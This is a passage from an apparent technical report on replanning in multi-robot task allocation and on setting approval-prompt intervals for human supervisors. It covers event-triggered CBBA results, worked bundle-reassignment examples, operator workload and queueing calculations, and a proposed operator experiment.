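The time limit in the last condition depends on how many tasks a robot loses in each exchange. If it loses at most one, it waits longer before the next exchange, and if it loses three or more, it waits less. With the published settings, one exchange with at most one loss is enough to raise the limit from its minimum to its maximum, but lowering it again takes about ten exchanges with three or more losses each. The robots therefore send fewer messages when conflicts are rare, but they are slow to resume frequent checks when conflicts begin.

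The main test simulated 20 robots rescuing victims in 50-minute missions. One hundred victims were always waiting. A robot had to reach each victim within 100 seconds, and each robot could rescue only certain victims. The table gives averages per mission, calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Rescues | Messages | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBBA | 435 | 5,428 | 1,234 |
| CBBA every 100 seconds, with the same control program as the event-triggered method | 656 | 1,623 | 566 |
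| Event-triggered CBBA | 636 | 557 | 87 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because both methods use a control program that keeps a robot on its target and handles failed actions. Event triggering cut messages by 66 percent and negotiations by 85 percent, and the small difference in rescues was not statistically significant. The large gain over plain CBBA can't be due to event triggering, since the version with fixed 100-second intervals achieved it too.

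The same comparison helps explain the method's apparent losses. With 500 victims waiting instead of 100, plain CBBA rescued 23 percent more than the event-triggered version, though it sent about 34 times as many messages. But the fixed-interval version did no better than the event-triggered one, so the shortfall probably comes from something those two share. When half of all the robots' actions failed, the event-triggered version was slightly ahead in Aznar and colleagues' totals, with 28,623 rescues to 28,364, although they write that fixed intervals worked better.

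Event triggering had a clearer disadvantage when the robots had 100 victims to rescue and no new ones arrived. Robots using it made about 91 trips per mission to victims they then could not rescue, compared with 74 for fixed intervals and 64 for plain CBBA. On a supervisor's map, each of these trips would look like a robot flying to a victim and then leaving.

Aznar and colleagues report messages, negotiations, rescues and wasted trips, but not how often a task passed from one robot to another. The number of negotiations is a poor substitute because the robots changed targets far more often than they negotiated. In the main test, they started 87 negotiations per mission but reached about 1,100 victims, including those they couldn't rescue. An operator could therefore see frequent changes on the map while the robots sent almost no radio messages.

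### Four more points for one more change

The three-vehicle example shows how a more stable plan can have a lower total value. A is doing T1 and B is doing T4 when the value of T1 to B rises to 70. T1 is still worth 50 to A. T4 is worth 30 to B on its own, 20 to B after T1, and 24 to C.

If the vehicles keep their bundles, B already has T4 and can add T1 for a gain of 60. This beats A's bid of 50, so B gets both tasks. If the vehicles rerun the whole auction, B takes T1 first and can then bid only 20 for T4, so C takes T4.

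| Response | T1 | T4 | Total | Tasks that change vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | B | 80 | 0 |
| Keep existing bundles | B | B | 90 | 1 |
| Full rerun | B | C | 94 | 2 |

The team version of CBBA-PR would find the 94-point plan by releasing only T4, the task with the lower bid. Two tasks would still change vehicles, because B would outbid A for T1 even though T1 was not released. The number of released tasks limits the number of reassignments only if the values of the other tasks stay the same.

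Subtracting a penalty for each reassignment makes the choice explicit. With a penalty of 2 points, the full rerun scores higher, at 90 to 88, but with a penalty of 5, keeping the bundles scores higher, at 85 to 84. The two options tie at a penalty of 4 points, which is the value gained by the second reassignment.

Whether the software accepts the 94-point plan can depend on which plan it uses for comparison. The 94-point plan is 17.5 percent better than making no change but only 4.4 percent better than the 90-point plan, so it meets a 5 percent acceptance margin in the first comparison but not in the second. The second comparison is the right one because the fleet can get 90 points with a single reassignment.

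The reliability of the estimated 4-point advantage also matters. Both plans send B to T1, so the choice between them depends only on whether C is really better placed than B for T4, where C is estimated to score 24 points and B 20. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the probability that C is the better choice is about 92 percent. If the standard deviation is 5, the probability falls to about 71 percent, and the second change is harder to justify.

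The score may also leave out factors that would decide which plan is better. If B would reach T4 just before a deadline, giving T4 to C protects against a delay at T1. But the 90-point plan leaves both A and C free, and if new targets are likely, a second spare vehicle could easily be worth more than 4 points.

### When a full replan is due

A repaired plan can become much worse after the next event. Suppose the vehicles kept their bundles, so B has both tasks, and B's value for T1 then falls from 70 to its original 48. B's bid of 60 for T1 is still on record, so A's bid of 50 can't beat it. B keeps both tasks, which are now worth 68 in total.

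| B's value for T1 | Total with bundles kept | Total with full reruns | Changes with bundles kept | Changes with full reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, at the start | 80 | 80 | – | – |
| Rises to 70 | 90 | 94 | 1 | 2 |
| Falls back to 48 | 68 | 80 | 0 | 2 |

The values are the same as at the start, but the fleet that kept its bundles is 12 points worse off. The other fleet has returned to its original plan after tasks changed vehicle four times. The case for replanning is now strong, because giving T1 back to A gains all 12 points with one reassignment. Resetting only T1, the last task in B's bundle, would be enough.

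A planner can detect this by computing a full plan in the background and scoring it and the current plan with the latest data. This is better than counting repairs, because a single repair can make the plan much worse or no worse at all. The planner should adopt the full plan only if the gain justifies the changes. In OPS-USERS, the central mission manager could do this. Calvo and Capitán describe a similar rule from a system for teams of people and robots, which replans when the current plan stops being feasible or its expected quality drops below a threshold.

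For a large fleet, computing a full plan after every event may take too long. The software could instead compute one after a set number of repairs, or whenever the repaired plan's score has dropped noticeably. Buckman also proposes a heuristic for identifying when the fleet can skip a full replan.

A full replan can become less disruptive to the operator as repairs accumulate. Suppose repairs have moved six of a plan's ten tasks since the operator last looked at it, and a full replan would differ from the plan the operator remembers in seven places. The operator has to learn six changes anyway, so the full replan adds only one. This holds only if the operator has not kept up with the repairs. An operator who followed each repair on the map knows the current plan, so the software should count every task that the full replan would move from its place in that plan.

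## Choosing a replanning interval

A full replan that changes the task list takes effect only after the operator approves it, so the designer has to decide how often the system should request approval. Frequent requests take up the operator's time, but long gaps between them leave new tasks waiting. The designer can estimate both effects before anyone supervises a mission.

### The workload budget

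If the operator reviews a plan once per interval, utilization is:

utilization = other work + (review time ÷ interval)

The shortest interval that keeps utilization under a chosen ceiling is then:

shortest interval = review time ÷ (ceiling − other work)

Suppose other work takes 45 percent of the operator's time, as in the high-load experiment, and each review takes ten seconds. If the utilization ceiling is 70 percent, reviews can take up at most 25 percent of the operator's time, so the interval has to be at least 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 seconds. Prompts every 30 seconds would bring utilization to about 78 percent, compared with 67 percent for prompts every 45 seconds and 53 percent for prompts every 120 seconds.

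The ten-second figure is only an illustration, and actual reviews were usually shorter. Clare reports averages of 2.9 and 3.2 seconds in the high-load missions and 6.5 seconds in the calmer missions with event-triggered prompts. Averages for individual calmer missions ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 seconds. Busy operators may have hurried, but they also had less to do on the review screen, because only operators in the calmer missions could change the planner's scoring criteria.

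Creating search tasks adds to the operator's workload, at about 2.8 seconds per task. Judging from Clare's error figures, operators with 30-second prompts created about six tasks every two minutes. This took 14 percent of their time, leaving only 11 percent for reviews. The table shows the shortest interval with and without this work.

| Average review time | Shortest interval without search tasks | Shortest interval with six search tasks every two minutes |
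|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds (high-load missions) | 12 s | 26 s |
| 6.5 seconds (calmer missions) | 26 s | 59 s |
| 10 seconds (illustration) | 40 s | 91 s |
| 14.8 seconds (slowest calmer mission) | 59 s | 135 s |

The budget also has to include reviews that operators start themselves. With 30-second prompts, the high-load operators made about 5.1 reviews every two minutes, although only four were prompted. At 2.9 seconds each, the reviews took 12 percent of their time and brought total utilization to about 71 percent. With only the four prompted reviews, utilization would have been 69 percent, just under the ceiling.

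The time operators spend on other work can also change a lot during a mission. In the calmer missions, it averaged 39 percent of their time in the first two minutes and 10 percent in the last two. It rose from 16 to 23 percent around the middle, when new orders allowed operators to destroy hostile targets. With 6.5-second reviews and no search tasks, the shortest replanning interval would be 21 seconds at the start and 11 seconds at the end. But one operator spent 74 percent of the first two minutes on other work, so no interval would have kept that person under the ceiling.

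### How firm the 70 percent ceiling is

Clare takes the ceiling from four earlier works, published between 1978 and 2009, that linked utilization above 70 percent to poorer performance. In the CHAS model, the value of an operator's interventions falls by 10 percent at a utilization of 75 percent, by 30 percent at 80 and by 90 percent at 90. Clare based the shape of this curve partly on a separate model of how stress affects decisions, so the exact percentages are modeling choices rather than measurements.

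The high-load experiment doesn't show where the workload ceiling is, because missions spent mostly above 70 percent went about as well as those spent mostly at or below it. In one of Clare's simulations, additional workload began to worsen performance at closer to 80 percent.

The interval depends heavily on the ceiling set for operator workload. If each review takes ten seconds and other work occupies 45 percent of the operator's time, a ceiling of 80 percent allows a prompt every 29 seconds, while a ceiling of 60 percent allows one only every 67 seconds.

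Clare also doubts utilization's premise that every busy second is equally demanding and that monitoring is effortless. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes an experiment that separated monitoring from interaction, with 24 people watching three to nine simulated automated road vehicles. Most earlier studies had mixed the two, and their estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to 12. A designer whose operators must watch the map closely should probably choose a utilization ceiling below 70 percent.

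### Adding the delay

New tasks that appear at random times wait half an interval on average, which is 15, 22.5 or 60 seconds with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. A ten-second review raises these delays to 25, 32.5 and 70 seconds. A boat moving at 10 meters a second could travel 250 meters during the shortest delay and 700 meters during the longest, which makes the area it could be in almost eight times as large.

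A prompt may also have to wait until the operator is free, and this wait grows with utilization. A simple queue shows how. Suppose jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length around an average of ten seconds, and the operator handles them in order. The average delay before approval is then:

delay = (interval ÷ 2) + 10 × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization) + 10

| Prompt interval | Wait for the prompt | Wait for the operator | Review | Total |
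|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 s | 36 s | 10 s | 61 s |
| 45 seconds | 22.5 s | 20.5 s | 10 s | 53 s |
| 120 seconds | 60 s | 11 s | 10 s | 81 s |

Shortening the interval from 120 to 45 seconds speeds up approval by 28 seconds, but shortening it further to 30 seconds slows approval by eight. In this example, the delay is shortest with an interval of about 44 seconds, and any interval from 35 to 60 seconds adds at most about three seconds. A designer can therefore choose an interval at the longer end of that range to interrupt the operator less.

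The queueing model probably overstates the wait at short intervals, because prompts come at regular times, which causes less crowding than random arrivals, and an operator can put off a chat message to deal with an urgent plan.

However, the calculation assumes that the operator understands the situation when the review starts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of vehicles one person could control by up to 67 percent, which would reduce a prediction of nine vehicles to three. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. This kind of waiting lowered predicted capacity by 36 percent even when the software acted on its own unless the operator stepped in. After an alert that there is a plan to review, the operator may still need time to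 work out what has happened since the last plan.

### What too little replanning costs

Some delays are more serious than losing a few seconds of tracking. Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026) studied a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle to recharge in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*. If either vehicle is late, the drone may run out of power before it can land. When an action overruns its schedule, the software checks whether the drone can still reach the meeting point with enough energy to spare. If it can't, the software drops stops from the flight or moves the meeting point.

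Mondal and colleagues simulated a drone that could fly for 100 seconds, with software set to bring it back within 90. They added wind gusts and position errors and made the drone 15 percent slower than the planner assumed. Among flights planned to last more than 80 seconds, 83 percent exceeded the 90-second limit without replanning, compared with 20 percent with replanning.

The speed reduction made overruns very likely, since a planned 80 seconds of flying would take about 94. Rates of exactly five in six and one in five also suggest that there were few risky flights. A flight that exceeded 90 seconds had used up its safety margin but had not necessarily drained its battery. The study compared replanning with no replanning, so it shows the harm of keeping an outdated plan but not which interval is best.

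One of their examples shows why some changes can't wait for a scheduled prompt. The flight was planned to take 88 seconds, two seconds under the limit. After the first leg ran late, the software dropped a stop and moved the meeting point, and after the second leg it dropped another stop. A supervisor prompted every 30 seconds would have seen the first change 15 seconds late on average. With prompts every 120 seconds, the flight might have ended before the supervisor saw either change.

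### Shortening the interval when risk rises

Instead of using one interval throughout, software can replan more often when the current choice is more likely to become wrong. Zhao and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *Decentralized Multi-UAV Routing in the Presence of Disturbances*, use this rule for drones that visit a set of fixed points in changing wind:

τ = α × (1 + β ÷ *r*)

Here τ (tau) is the time until a drone next reconsiders where to go, α is the minimum interval, and β controls how much longer the drone waits when risk is low. The risk *r* compares the energy needed to reach the drone's current goal with the energy needed to reach another point. Because the wind may change, each has a range:

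*r* = (most energy for current goal − least energy for alternative) ÷ (most energy for alternative − least energy for current goal)

If the top line is negative, *r* is zero. The drone calculates *r* for every alternative and uses the largest value.

Suppose the current goal needs between 40 and 60 joules and the best alternative needs between 50 and 90. The risk is (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.2. If α is 10 seconds and β is 2, the drone reconsiders after 10 × (1 + 2 ÷ 0.2) = 110 seconds. If the wind shifts and the alternative's range becomes 45 to 70 joules, the risk rises to 0.5 and the interval falls to 50 seconds. If the ranges don't overlap, the risk is zero and the interval becomes infinite, so a practical version needs a maximum.

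In the simulations, this way of timing replanning brought no benefit in low wind, and in high wind it sometimes saved energy and sometimes wasted it. Zhao and Bonakdarpour explain that the next stop that takes the least energy to reach isn't always on the route that takes the least energy overall. Dividing the remaining points among the drones again at fixed intervals did help. With four drones and 30 points, doing this every ten seconds was 13 percent more energy-efficient than every 80 seconds.

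Those simulations had no operator, so frequent changes added to no one's workload. A supervisor who needed ten seconds to review each new division of tasks would have had no time for anything else.

The definition of risk is also a problem for a supervised fleet, because *r* is highest when two choices need similar amounts of energy, which is when switching between them usually gains least and noise causes the most churn. The interval for prompting the operator should depend on how much harm a late decision would do. A choice between two equally good boats doesn't justify an early prompt, but an unassigned high-priority target might.

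### Fixed, operator-set and risk-based intervals

A fixed interval is the easiest to test and to explain in training, and operators know when to expect the next prompt. But it can't respond to changes in the operator's workload or the mission. An interval that suits the busy start of a mission may cause needless delay at the end.

Letting operators set the interval allows for differences between people, such as the more than sixfold range in average review time. Most operators in the adjustable-interval experiment by Clare and colleagues changed the setting, but the intervals they chose were a poor guide to how often they reviewed plans. A busy operator may also have no time to adjust the interval. The designer still has to choose a sensible starting value and limits.

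A replanning interval based on mission risk does not account for the operator's workload. Risk and workload often rise together because a newly found hostile target can bring classification work, chat messages and a weapon decision all at once. The software would then send more prompts just when the operator had the least time for them.

The workload budget can set a lower limit for routine prompts:

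prompt interval = the larger of the risk-based interval and the shortest interval the workload allows

Suppose the risk-based rule gives an interval of 50 seconds, other work takes 60 percent of the operator's time, and each review takes 6.5 seconds. A 70 percent workload ceiling leaves 10 percent of the operator's time for reviews. That allows at most one prompt every 65 seconds, so the software waits 65 seconds instead of 50. An urgent change should still reach the operator immediately, and the software can make room for it by holding back routine messages and minor plan improvements.

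### Different intervals for different decisions

The planner can usually swap tasks between vehicles without prompting the operator, provided the approved task list stays the same. If a swap saves ten seconds of flying, waiting an average of 15 seconds for approval takes longer than the time saved. A minimum time between swaps is more useful, because it lets the operator keep up with them on the map. The designer can set this separately from the prompt interval and show the net changes at the next review. If the choice of vehicle matters for a reason not included in the score, such as a special camera, the operator should be able to lock that assignment or require approval before it changes.

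The workload budget and the delay calculation apply mainly to changes to the task list, because these changes need the operator's judgment about what the mission should achieve. Several low-priority search tasks can wait for a single review. A high-priority target may warrant a separate prompt, because its value can disappear before the next scheduled review.

Decisions that lead to weapon use shouldn't follow a timer. A wrong launch is irreversible, so the operator needs time to check the target and the rules in force, and the software should never treat a missed prompt as consent. The prompt interval can still delay a launch, because the armed aircraft in OPS-USERS can't start a new neutralize task until the operator approves the task list.

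The launch window in OPS-USERS opens on top of the map. While it is open, the software should hold back routine plan prompts and keep the armed aircraft's assignment fixed, unless safety requires a change. If the target's classification or the orders change before the operator decides, the software should withdraw the request and display a new one with the updated information.

### A test before fielding

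These calculations can narrow the choice of interval, but only a test with operators can show how often they will review plans and what they will miss. Such a test could add a 60-second interval to the four-condition experiment described earlier. The resulting six conditions would combine prompts every 30, 60 or 120 seconds with a planner that either reassigns tasks freely or keeps most assignments in place.

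Each operator should supervise a mission in every condition, in an order that varies between operators, because people improve with practice. In Clare's 48-person experiment, operators spent 16 percent less time on each review in their second mission than in their first, and answered secondary tasks 21 percent faster. Experimenters should also rotate the scenarios among the conditions, so that an easy scenario doesn't make one interval look better. About 34 operators would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions if the average difference is half the standard deviation of the differences across operators.

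The software and the experimenters would record four main things:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Plan changes | Every change of vehicle or next task, with the time, including changes made without approval |
| Reviews | Whether a prompt or the operator started the review, how long it took and what the operator decided |
| Missed changes | Answers to questions about which vehicle has which task, asked while the simulation is paused and the display hidden |
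| Mission value | A score calculated afterwards from the targets' true positions and identities, including losses from late approvals |

The pauses might remind operators to watch for swaps, so there should be only a few, at unpredictable times. The experimenters should compare results by assigned interval, not by how often operators chose to review plans. The test should also include a vehicle failure and a launch decision during a busy period, because averages from routine missions could hide a dangerous delay.

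A test that releases new tasks to the vehicles on the same schedule in every condition shows how prompts affect the operator's attention. To show how the whole system would perform in use, including the effect of waiting for approval, a test has to release tasks only after the operator approves them. A designer choosing an interval needs the second kind of test, but may need both to understand a poor result. If long intervals do harm only when tasks have to wait for approval, letting the software release routine tracking tasks by itself could help more than prompting the operator more often.

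Before the test, the designer should decide how much mission value is worth giving up for fewer interruptions, and set limits on missed changes and on delays to urgent tasks. If the limit on lost value is 3 percent and the best condition scores 100, any interval that scores at least 97 and meets the other limits is acceptable. The longest acceptable interval would usually be best, since it leaves the operator the most time for unexpected work.
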